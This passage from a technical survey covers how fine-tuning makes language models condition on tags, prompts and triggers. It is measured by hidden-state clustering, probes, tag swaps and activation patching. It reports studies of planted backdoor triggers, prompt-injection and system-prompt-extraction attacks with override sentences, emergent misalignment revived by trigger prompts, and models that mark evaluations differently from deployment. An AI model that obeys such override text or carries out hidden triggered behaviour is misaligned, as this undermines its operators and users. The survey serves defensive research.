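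They applied t-SNE before k-means when this improved the match, which biases the scores upward. The result doesn't depend on t-SNE, though. They also used the full hidden states to find the nearest training examples to instructions the model had not seen. The share of these neighbours from the right task rose sharply during training.

For the first few epochs, the model's training loss fell, but its answers were almost all wrong. Accuracy then rose abruptly. Wu and Varshney suggest that the model first learns to identify the task and then learns to solve it. The timing fits this account, but a control model trained with the instructions shuffled among tasks would be a stronger test, because it would show how much of the clustering comes from learning to predict the instructions themselves.

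### Separation that fine-tuning did not create

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, which may already have many of the clusters, whereas Wu and Varshney trained their model from random weights. They repeated the analysis on five open models, using 16 natural-language tasks in three categories (knowledge, linguistics and translation) with 50 ChatGPT paraphrases of each task description. The table gives the ARI at each model's best layer, first against the three categories and then against a finer label that combines the original task description with the specific input and output.

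| Model | Instruction-tuned | Category | Description and input–output pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-7B | no | 0.872 | 0.903 |
| LLaMa-13B | no | 0.855 | 0.893 |
| LLaMa-2-7B-Instruct | yes | 0.756 | 0.890 |
| GPT-J-6B | no | 0.697 | 0.345 |
| Instruct-GPT-J-6B | yes | 0.749 | 0.084 |

The hidden states of all five models cluster by category, with or without instruction tuning. Someone who plotted only LLaMa-2-7B-Instruct could easily have attributed its clusters to instruction tuning.

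GPT-J-6B and its instruction-tuned version are the only before-and-after pair. After instruction tuning, the match with the categories rises by 0.052 and the match with the finer label falls by 0.261. This could mean that tuning made the model group prompts more by type of task and less by finer detail. However, this is only one pair, and the best layer may differ between the two models, so part of the change could come from comparing different layers.

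Separation can also come from the architecture. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed how a model embeds its input to make it less likely to obey instructions hidden in data. Instruction tokens keep their usual embedding. For data tokens, the model rotates the embedding by 90 degrees, taking its coordinates in pairs:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

A token's data vector is therefore always at right angles to its instruction vector. The rotation is fixed, so training cannot alter it.

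The ASIDE paper compared four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. "Base" had no instruction tuning. "Vanilla" had ordinary instruction tuning, with special tokens around the instruction and the data. "ISE" used an earlier method that adds a learned vector to the data embeddings, and "ASIDE" rotated the data embeddings. At every layer, the paper trained a linear probe to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, using 517 prompts. These came from a dataset in which half the examples had their data replaced with another randomly chosen instruction, so that a probe could not rely on words typical of instructions.

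In Base and Vanilla, the probe needed several layers to become reliable. In ASIDE, it scored 100% at the embedding layer and stayed the most accurate throughout. In ISE, it also started at 100% but fell to about Vanilla's level in later layers.

ASIDE's perfect score at the embedding layer comes from the rotation, not from training. The rotation would create the same distinction in a model with no fine-tuning, so the right "before" model for ASIDE is the base model with the rotation switched on rather than the plain Base. Comparing that model with the fine-tuned ASIDE model would show how much fine-tuning contributes to keeping the distinction in later layers.

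The plain Base is the right comparison for Vanilla, and it also separates instructions from data after a few layers. Token position may explain part of this separation. The training template puts the instruction first, in the system turn, and the data after it, in the user turn. If the probe's prompts had the same order, a probe could do well by detecting how far into the prompt a token was. Models fine-tuned to distinguish roles have also learned to use position as a shortcut.

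The behavioural results show that early separation is not enough. Zverev and colleagues scored each model with the planted-request test from their earlier work on separating instructions from data. ASIDE scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than Vanilla across six models. ISE did not consistently improve scores, even though its embeddings separated the two roles perfectly in the probe experiment. ASIDE carried out planted requests in the data almost twice as often when the researchers gave those requests instruction embeddings, so the model relies on the rotation.

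### Clusters that follow the answer

Fine-tuning often changes late layers the most, and the clusters there may reflect what the model is about to write. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a planted trigger, the phrase "Current year: 2024", which made the model begin its answer with "Aha". They used t-SNE to plot the state of the last input token for prompts from a sentiment-classification dataset. At the final layer, prompts with the trigger clustered well apart from ordinary prompts. At layer 17, the states for different triggers formed complex patterns that were hard to summarise.

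The separation at the final layer follows almost directly from the behaviour. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this state alone:

p(next token) = softmax(U · norm(h))

where U is a fixed matrix and norm is the final normalisation. If the model writes "Aha" after one prompt and a sentiment label after another, the two states have to differ. A plot of them is therefore another view of the output and adds little to a behavioural test.

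A second experiment fits this explanation. Lin and colleagues trained the poisoned model to give the same fixed reply to two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". At the final layer, the hidden states for the new triggers clustered closely with those for the original trigger, even though the new triggers shared no words with it. The researchers attribute this to the new training having partly overwritten the response to the original trigger, so that all three triggers led to similar text. Their full method also includes a training term that pulls the states for the two new triggers together, but they report that the overwriting happens without it, though less completely.

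The plots come from poisoned models, so they don't show how far apart the same prompts were before the poisoning. The phrase "Current year: 2024" would also change the last token's state in a clean model. Running the clean Qwen model on the same prompts, and adding a dummy trigger such as "Current year: 2023", would give all four terms of Δ. The layers before the last would be the most informative, since the answer determines less of the state there.

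An earlier study, *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024), traced in more detail which layers fine-tuning affects. It compared few-shot prompting with LoRA fine-tuning as ways of improving Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on MMLU. Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning brought the models to about the accuracy that five worked examples gave. The researchers extracted the last token's hidden states for 9,181 questions and clustered them by density peaks, an approach that Doimo also applied to image classifiers.

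Including five examples in the prompt made the hidden states in early layers cluster by subject, such as medicine or law. Fine-tuning changed the early clusters little, but made the states in later layers cluster by answer letter. The table gives approximate ARI values.

| Model | Subject, early layers, five examples | Answer, late layers, five examples | Answer, late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
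| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.2 |

Without examples, the match between clusters and subjects was below 0.27 in all three base models. In the two smaller models, the two methods thus produced very different clusters despite similar accuracy. In the largest model, the late layers looked much more alike under both methods.

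In the tag test, it's better to use the same prompts for both models and accept that the base model will answer badly. A base model often needs worked examples to do a task at all, while the fine-tuned model does it without them. But adding examples can raise an ARI from under 0.27 to 0.82 with no change in the weights. If only the base model's prompts included examples, any difference between the two models could come from the prompt.

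Late-layer clusters by answer are a second reason for caution, because they will also look like clusters by tag if one tag usually leads to "yes" and the other to "no". Comparing prompts that have different tags but the same answer distinguishes the two explanations.

Doimo and colleagues also measured how far each layer had moved from the base model, using checkpoints from step 2 to step 752 for the two smaller models. Their measure, neighbourhood overlap, is the share of each state's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models:

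overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_base(i) ∩ N_ft(i)| / k

Here N(i) is the set of neighbours of prompt i. Each model's neighbours come from its own states, so a global shift does not affect the overlap. At the end of training, the overlap in Llama-3-8B and Mistral fell from about 0.5 at layer 13 to 0.3 at layer 17. In Llama-3-70B, it fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after layer 33 of 80. The overlap shows where fine-tuning rearranged the states, but not whether the change is related to a tag. A researcher could use it to choose layers before measuring Δ, instead of picking the layer with the highest Δ afterwards.

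### When training with tags lowers probe accuracy

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that training on tagged text can make the distinction behind the tags harder to find in the hidden states. They generated artificial sentences from 32 grammars. Five yes-or-no choices determined the grammar of each sentence, and metadata tokens at the start could state these choices. They pre-trained 12-layer models with metadata that gave none, one, three or all five of the choices. When a model's training included metadata, about half of its training sentences had it and the rest had blank tokens in its place.

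The models learned to use the metadata. They predicted the next token much better when test sentences included it than when they didn't. On sentences without metadata, they did about as well on average as a model trained without any.

Higuchi and colleagues then removed the metadata and tested whether probes could recover the choices from the text alone. They averaged the hidden states over five consecutive tokens and trained one linear classifier per choice. A prediction counted as correct only if every classifier was right, so chance for all five binary choices was 1/2⁵, about 3%. After five tokens of text, the probes were near chance for models trained with three or five choices in the metadata, and notably better for the model trained without metadata. The gap had largely closed after 50 to 100 tokens.

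The outputs followed the same pattern. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence without metadata and checked whether it completed the sentence grammatically. The table shows the percentage of grammatical completions.

| Choices given in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
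| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Higuchi and colleagues conclude that training with metadata impairs a model's ability to infer the grammar from limited text. This may be partly because those models were trained less on this task. If all the models saw the same number of sentences, the ones trained with metadata had to infer the grammar from text alone only about half as often.

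These were separate models pre-trained from scratch, so the size of the effect may not carry over to fine-tuning. But the same design could mislead a researcher running the tag test. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on encyclopedia articles with one tag and forum posts with another. The researcher removes the tags, probes for the source of the text and finds lower accuracy than in the base model. The model may still have learned to condition on the tags, and may be worse at inferring the source from the text because the tags supplied it during fine-tuning. The probe without tags measures how well the model recognises the source from content. Δ is computed with the tags in place and the content crossed, so it measures how fine-tuning changed the model's response to the tags.

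## Checking the clusters against behaviour

A positive Δ means that fine-tuning pushed the hidden states for the trained tags further apart than those for the dummy tags. The model's outputs may still depend very little on the tags, so the researcher has to test the outputs as well.

### Swapping the tag and keeping the content

This test can reuse the crossed prompts. The researcher gives the model each content under both tags and compares what it writes. If the answers are single words, their probabilities are enough to compute the conditioning C. For longer answers, the researcher can sample K outputs yₖ under tag s₀ and compute the probability of each one under both tags:

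Ĉ = (1/K) Σₖ [ log p(yₖ | c, s₀) − log p(yₖ | c, s₁) ]

The average over contents estimates C with the KL divergence, as long as the samples come from the model's full distribution (temperature 1, with no unlikely tokens cut off). Comparing sampled texts directly is less reliable, since even two samples under the same tag usually differ.

If C is close to zero, the model doesn't condition on the tag for these contents, however distinct the clusters are. If C is large, the tag affects the output, but the base model may have responded to it just as strongly.

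Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-3.5, which they had fine-tuned on data meant to make it prioritise system instructions over user instructions. They wrote 50 prompts in ten domains, such as finance and law. In each prompt, the system turn told the model to refuse a certain kind of request, and the user turn made one. They then added a sentence telling the model to set its constraints aside, either at the end of the system turn or at the start of the user turn. Moving the sentence between these positions changed the turn boundary but not the order of the words. The table shows how often each model refused.

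| Model | Override in the user turn | Override in the system turn |
|---|---|---|
| Base GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

With ten responses per prompt, the fine-tuned model's two refusal rates differ by only three responses in 500. The model refused wherever the sentence appeared, and it was less sensitive to the role than its base model. Someone who saw only the 99.8% rate could have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to give the system turn priority.

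The gap shrank from 26 percentage points to 0.6, and neither of two caveats explains why. It is debatable what a model should do when a system turn sets a constraint and then cancels it, and even the base model usually refused. There could also be a difference in the underlying probabilities that rates this close to 100% don't show.

### Swapping the content and keeping the tag

Changing the content under a fixed tag shows whether the model relies on a proxy. Suppose fine-tuning taught a model to write formally after encyclopedia articles, which all had one tag, and casually after forum posts, which all had another. The researcher then tests all four combinations and finds these rates of formal writing:

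| Content | Encyclopedia tag | Forum tag |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article | 95% | 80% |
| Forum post | 25% | 5% |

Changing the tag shifts the rate by 15 or 20 points, and changing the content shifts it by 70 or 75. The model conditions on the tag, but the content has about four times as much effect. Comparing only the two combinations that occurred in training, at 95% and 5%, would have suggested a tag effect of 90 points.

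In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues found that a model achieved good test scores by relying on a proxy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. GPT-4 wrote user inputs that could be read either as material for the system's task or as separate requests. In one example, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user input is a question about what would happen if humans could live forever. The correct output is "Hypothetical".

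The behavioural test used attacks against a password checker. None of these attacks resembled the training data, so the model could not pass by recognising their wording. Three of the four attack sets try to extract the system prompt, and the fourth tries to make the model grant access. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each version of the model resisted.

| Version | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust extraction | TensorTrust hijacking |
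|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After the first dataset | 90 | 86 | 33 | 33 |
| After the dataset with swapped examples | 94 | 94 | 96 | 72 |

Training on the first dataset produced large gains, but the remaining failures looked odd. For instance, the model obeyed a user's request to check a sentence's grammar, a task similar to those in its training data. The researchers therefore swapped the contents of the system and user turns, which revealed the task-type proxy. They then added swapped examples, in which the correct output ignores the user turn, to the training data and obtained the scores in the last row.

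Swapping the contents of two turns cannot rule out every proxy. The system turn still comes first, so a model that obeys whichever text comes first will also pass the test. A researcher can only detect that proxy by moving the system turn so that it no longer comes first.

### Removing, paraphrasing or moving the tag

Removing the tag shows how the model behaves by default. If its outputs without a tag match those under s₁, then s₀ triggers a different behaviour. But if every training example had a tag, a prompt without one is unfamiliar, and the outputs may change for that reason alone.

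The researcher should also check the exact text that reaches the model. The chat template for Qwen2.5, for example, inserts a default system prompt when the researcher supplies none. If it also did this during fine-tuning, the supposedly untagged test prompts contain a string that appeared in every training example.

Paraphrasing the tag shows which of its features matter. If the behaviour survives a change of wording, the model responds to the meaning or to something else the two versions share. If it disappears, the model may depend on the exact string, or the paraphrase may not mean what the researcher assumed. For example, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign in its answers during evaluations. On MMLU, telling the model that the interaction was not an evaluation almost eliminated the sign, but telling it that it was in deployment left the rate almost unchanged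 at 98.3%. Donnelly and colleagues point out that a deployed model can still be undergoing evaluation. A researcher who tried only the deployment wording would have concluded that the model ignored such statements.

Moving the tag, or the text it governs, tests whether the model relies on position. Wang and colleagues inserted harmless general sentences into the system turn, either before or after the key instruction. Inserting them before the instruction made the fine-tuned model much more likely to obey the user, while inserting them after it had a fairly small effect.

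To examine this more closely, they designed an attack that succeeds if the reply starts with a particular word instead of "Yes" or "No". This let them read the model's scores for these words directly. In this test, the first inserted sentences cut the model's success rate from 100% to below 50%, and further sentences lowered it gradually.

The meaning of the inserted sentences could have caused the drop, so the researchers also tried meaningless filler tokens. In another test, they left the text unchanged and altered only the position IDs, the numbers that encode where each token is. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the system text as instructions as it moved further from the start. The position-ID test is more convincing because every token stays the same. The researchers infer that the model gave special status to the very beginning of the text and treated everything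 after it alike.

Adding training examples with inserted sentences reduced the problem. But the researchers argue that patching one shortcut at a time leaves others to appear, so they tried to strengthen the difference between the roles instead. In their method, position-enhanced fine-tuning, the system tokens keep their position IDs and every user token moves up by a fixed distance d:

position of user token = original position + d

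They chose d by validation loss, which gave 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma-2-9b-it. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the new method, both on the first dataset. The figures are again percentages of attacks resisted.

| Attack set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, position gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90 | 85 | 99 | 99 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 86 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
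| TensorTrust extraction | 33 | 62 | 70 | 92 |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 33 | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The gap helped most against TensorTrust extraction, but for Llama it helped much less than the swapped examples, which raised the two TensorTrust scores to 96 and 72. Combining the gap with the swapped examples made both models more robust to inserted sentences. Fine-tuning the embeddings of the delimiter tokens, which should have made the role markers more distinctive, had little effect.

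Like the rotation in ASIDE, the position gap marks the role of every token by design. That may be enough for security, since an attacker who controls only the text can't change the position IDs. But the model could be relying on the gap alone, without having learned to read the role markers. Removing the gap while keeping the markers would test this.

### Comparing outputs with the base model's

A researcher can compare a fine-tuned model with its base by measuring how far apart their outputs are for the same prompt. Wang and colleagues did this on 500 ordinary instructions and found that fine-tuning with the position gap moved the outputs no further from the base model's than ordinary fine-tuning did. This comparison is useful for checking side effects, but it doesn't measure whether the model conditions on the tags, because the outputs can change equally under every tag.

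Measuring learned conditioning requires running the tag swap on both models and subtracting, with dummy tags as a control:

L′ = [C(fine-tuned, trained) − C(base, trained)] − [C(fine-tuned, dummy) − C(base, dummy)]

This is the behavioural counterpart of Δ. A value near zero means the trained tags gained no more influence over the outputs than arbitrary strings did.

The two models can also be compared separately under each tag. If their outputs diverge a lot under s₀ and hardly at all under s₁, fine-tuning changed the behaviour mainly under s₀, as it would if s₀ were a trigger. Similar divergences under both tags are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning could have moved the outputs in the same direction or in opposite directions.

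### Behaviour tied to a training prompt

If a model has learned to produce an unwanted behaviour only under certain conditions, removing a prompt after training can make the behaviour seem to have disappeared. This has become important in research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics.

One countermeasure is inoculation prompting. Developers add a system prompt to the training data that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then use the model without that prompt. They hope the request will account for the behaviour, so that training will change the model's general behaviour less. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) demonstrates this with training answers all in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still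 answered in English at test time.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt describing the model as a malicious, evil assistant. Similar but harmless system prompts, such as one describing a truth-seeking AI, then led the model to give misaligned answers to general questions. The same harmless prompts had no such effect on GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning or on a version fine-tuned on secure code, so the effect came from the training on insecure code.

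In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions for these 90 answers shared a distinctive formatting instruction. A model trained on this data without inoculation identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when that instruction was present. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and tested them with the same formatting instruction. They excluded one model in which inoculation had failed. Most of the other nine almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so close to 100% of the time with the training prompt.

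The paraphrase "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back at rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the random seed. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back at substantial rates, so these models had not learned a rule that depended on the meaning of the prompt. With a different inoculation prompt, however, only very similar wordings brought the persona back. The range of wordings that trigger the persona can therefore vary a lot between training runs and inoculation prompts.

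The same problem occurs without inoculation. When 90% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary chat, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. A system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string raised this to 25%. When the model was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats, 0.41% of its answers with the coding prompt were still misaligned, or roughly ten in 2,400.

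Some forms of training weaken the conditioning. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of its answers with the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

Riché and Warncke argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) that part of the improvement earlier work attributed to inoculation could come simply from changing the prompt between training and testing. If a fixed prompt accompanies every training example, the model may tie whatever it learns to that prompt, whether or not the prompt asks for anything relevant. Testing without the prompt then makes every learned trait look weaker, including the ones the developers wanted.

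They tested this in seven setups, using irrelevant prompts in much the same role as dummy tags. In several setups, an irrelevant sentence (such as a fact about Venus or bismuth) suppressed some of the learned behaviour. Using many paraphrases of the inoculation prompt, so that the model had no single string to rely on, often restored the wanted trait but usually restored some of the unwanted trait too. In their version of the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, however, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise better. Each result comes from one random seed, and they do not claim that the effect explains all of inoculation's success.

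*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports that caution. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the unwanted trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, so a change of prompt between training and testing cannot explain that part.

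A new token resembles no ordinary text, so it might mark a cleaner boundary than an English prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried such a token with a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. They first trained the model on documents describing AI systems that behave unsafely only in a quarantine mode, which the token names. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. When tested without the token, the model gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a control that had the same system prompts in fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents.

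To test whether the token alone controlled the behaviour, the researchers changed one word in an otherwise ordinary system prompt. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| System prompt | Risky-advice questions | Other misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21 | 17 |
| Assistant in sandbox mode | 38 | 27 |
| Assistant in simulation mode | 43 | 33 |
| Assistant in quarantine mode | 51 | 37 |

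None of these prompts contained the new token. Before the risky-advice fine-tuning, the model scored 0% on the first measure and 2% on the second with all four prompts, so the later differences between prompts show that it learned to condition on them during that fine-tuning. It had learned to respond to a family of related descriptions as well as to the token.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the prompt's format acted as a proxy. In a reinforcement learning experiment, they rewarded a model for giving risky advice and for following precise formatting instructions in the same answer. Afterwards, adding formatting instructions to unrelated questions made misaligned answers more common even without the token, so a test that varied only the token would have missed the effect.

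### Predicting triggers from hidden states

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri et al., 2026) tested whether hidden states can predict which prompts will bring a behaviour back. Its results are the closest evidence so far that analysing a model's representations can predict its learned conditioning.

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, fine-tuned on five sets of harmful advice with the malicious-assistant prompt for inoculation. It tested 18 system prompts, ranging from requests for bad advice to ordinary professional roles, with 50 sampled answers to each of eight general questions. On average, the 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. A second experiment used answers in capitals, an inoculation prompt that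 asked for capitals, and 20 test prompts.

For each system prompt t, they took the hidden state h(q, t) at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, for a separate set Q of questions. They compared it with μ, the mean state at that position over all the training examples with the inoculation prompt:

similarity(t) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q cos( h(q, t), μ )

They then calculated the rank correlation between this similarity and how often each prompt brought the behaviour back. For comparison, they repeated the calculation using the similarity in wording between each prompt and the inoculation prompt, measured by a separate text-embedding model.

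| Behaviour | Model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Answers in capitals | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Answers in capitals | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The capitals results look the strongest but are less informative than the others. Kwon and colleagues used layers 27 and 47, which are the last layers of their respective models if numbering starts at 0. A final-layer state determines the probabilities of the first token of the answer, so it should be similar whenever the model is about to write in capitals. The test prompts were also difficult for the text measure, because several mentioned upper or lower case only to forbid capitals, while others asked for the style of a town crier or royal herald without mentioning capitals.

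For misaligned answers, the best layers were 16 of 28 and 32 of 48, where the state determines the output less directly. Hidden states had a moderate advantage over wording here. But there were only 18 prompts, and a correlation of 0.77 from a single sample of that size has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers also chose the layer with the highest correlation, which biases the result upwards unless they used different prompts to choose it. A caption mentions held-out prompts for this step, but the appendix lists only one set of prompts per behaviour.

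Kwon and colleagues describe their results as correlational. They also don't report the same similarities for the models before fine-tuning. If the base model's hidden states predicted the triggers equally well, that would show that fine-tuning had attached a behaviour to an existing similarity between prompts, without changing how the model represents them. The method would still be useful, perhaps even before fine-tuning.

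Donnelly and colleagues had much less success with individual prompts. They used the section sign as a label and tested whether interpretability methods could predict it from hidden states before it appeared. They built every method on the base model so that none could learn what the sign meant.

One method was a set of ten linear probes. Another, the Jacobian Lens, converts a hidden state into scores for words using an averaged linear approximation of the remaining layers. The last, an Activation Oracle, is a copy of the base model trained to answer questions about a hidden state inserted into it. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each, measured just before the model began its reasoning.

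| Test prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

Even these medians are inflated, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes after seeing the scores, and in BBH the opening word of the prompt is nearly enough to identify the answer. Without BBH, the probe's median falls to 0.527, close to chance. The hidden states may still contain the information, since a probe trained on the fine-tuned model with the section sign as its label might do better, but no such label would exist for an unknown behaviour.

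The two studies' results are compatible because their tasks differed. Kwon and colleagues knew the training context, took their reference from the fine-tuned model and averaged over many questions to rank a few system prompts. Donnelly and colleagues classified single prompts, using methods that had no information about the fine-tuning. One could find out how much of the difference between their results comes from knowing the training context by measuring how close each prompt's state is to the average state of the training prompts that led to a section sign.

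### Conditions nobody thought to test

Hidden-state similarity could reduce the compute needed to search for triggers, because it takes one pass through the model per question and no sampled answers. A researcher could screen thousands of candidate prompts this way and run behavioural tests only on those whose hidden states are closest to the reference states. The candidates would still have to include something like the real trigger, and the reference states would have to come from the right part of the training data.

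Dubiński and colleagues show how hard such a trigger can be to guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was on a fishing trip. Someone who didn't know about the recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing, and a plot of hidden states from ordinary prompts would include no prompts about fishing trips.

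## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the separation

Swapping the tag can show that it affects the output, but not that the effect passes through the hidden states in the plot, because the two runs also differ at other tokens and layers. To test a particular state or direction, the researcher changes it partway through a run and sees what the model writes.

### Patching a state from one prompt into another

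Suppose the fine-tuned model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under tag s₀ and 0.5 under tag s₁. The researcher runs a definition under s₀ and saves its hidden state at one layer and token. They then run the same definition under s₁, overwrite the state at that layer and token with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish:

h(c, s₁) ← h(c, s₀)

The share of the tag's effect that the patch reproduces is

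R = [log p_patched(y) − log p(y | c, s₁)] / [log p(y | c, s₀) − log p(y | c, s₁)]

where y is the answer "yes". If the patch raises the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8, R is 0.80. A value near 1 supports the view that the model uses information in that state.

R is 1 in two places, whatever the model has learned. Patching all the tag's tokens before the first layer is the same as swapping the tag, and patching the last token after the last layer copies the other run's output. The informative places to patch are between these two, such as the last token of the definition in the middle layers.

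A full patch transfers everything that differs between the two states, and the separation in the plot may be only a small part of that. To test a single direction, given by a vector v of length 1, the researcher can transfer only the component along it:

h′ = h(c, s₁) + [(h(c, s₀) − h(c, s₁)) · v] v

If this reproduces as much of the effect as the full patch, the direction carries most of what matters at that point.

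A patched run combines one token's state from a prompt with s₀ and the other tokens' states from a prompt with s₁. This mismatch may itself change the output, so the researcher should also patch in states from a prompt with a dummy tag. A low R doesn't prove that the model ignores the tag, because later layers can get information about the original tag from unpatched tokens, which may undo the patch. Patching every token from the tag onwards prevents this, but the result no longer shows which token mattered.

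*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of patching to study trigger phrases in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers had planted two three-word Latin phrases in the pre-training data. One makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. For each language, Lasnier and colleagues wrote ten fake triggers with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They then patched activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one and measured the change in the log probability of the continuation's first token.

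The trigger's information formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The researchers also patched attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module, one at a time. The ten heads with the largest effect overlapped with the ten that mattered most when the text itself was in French or German. The Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two sets combined, was between 0.18 and 0.43, while random sets would give less than 0.01. The trigger therefore seems to work partly through components the model already uses to choose a language.

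To check this, they switched off the overlapping heads and compared the effect with that of switching off random heads. For German, the model became substantially worse at predicting the continuation. For French, they found no significant difference in the 8B and 24B models. They suggest that French is a default for models trained on so much of it. The French result could also mean that other heads compensated for the ones switched off.

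### Removing a direction

The practice of testing probes by removal goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which proposed deleting a property from a model's representations and measuring how much its predictions change. In BERT, how well a probe could detect a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

For a unit vector v, the deletion is

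h′ = h − (h · v) v

which sets the state's coordinate along v to zero. The natural choice for v is the difference between the two tags' mean states, scaled to length 1. Removing it makes the two means equal, so a logistic-regression probe trained on the resulting states can do no better than a constant prediction, for the same reason as in the reasoning study's residual test.

Removing a trained probe's direction erases less of the separation than removing the difference of means. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, removing the probe's direction leaves 87% of the gap between the means, and a second probe can still find the tag. The researcher then has to keep training new probes and removing their directions until accuracy falls to chance.

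If the model uses the direction, removing it should shrink the conditioning C towards zero while leaving other abilities intact. The researcher should also check the loss on unrelated text and read some of the outputs, because C would also be small if removing the direction made the model write nonsense under both tags.

The formula can cause damage of this kind when neither group is near zero along v. Suppose the coordinates are about 10 under one tag and 12 under the other. Setting both to 0 creates a state that the model never produces by itself. Removing only the deviation from the overall mean h̄ avoids this:

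h′ = h − [(h − h̄) · v] v

Now both coordinates become 11, so the model loses the difference between the tags and keeps the part they share.

A fair control changes the state by as much as the real test does, so removing a random direction is often too mild. In Pythia's 2,560 dimensions, a state of length 100 typically has a coordinate of about 2 (100/√2,560) along a random direction, so the plain formula would change the state by about 2 in the control and by 10 or 12 in the real test.

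If removal has no effect, the model may still use the tag. When the researcher removes the direction at one layer, a later attention module can attend to the tag again and restore the information. The state may also encode the tag nonlinearly, so a single direction doesn't capture it. Removing the direction at every later layer and token deals with the first problem but disturbs the model more.

### Steering along the difference of means

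Steering adds a multiple of the difference between the group means to the state:

h′ = h + α (μ₁ − μ₀)

Setting α = 1 moves a state with tag s₀ by the average effect of changing its tag to s₁. If the outputs then resemble those under s₁, and α = −1 has the opposite effect on prompts with s₁, the direction can produce the tag's effect.

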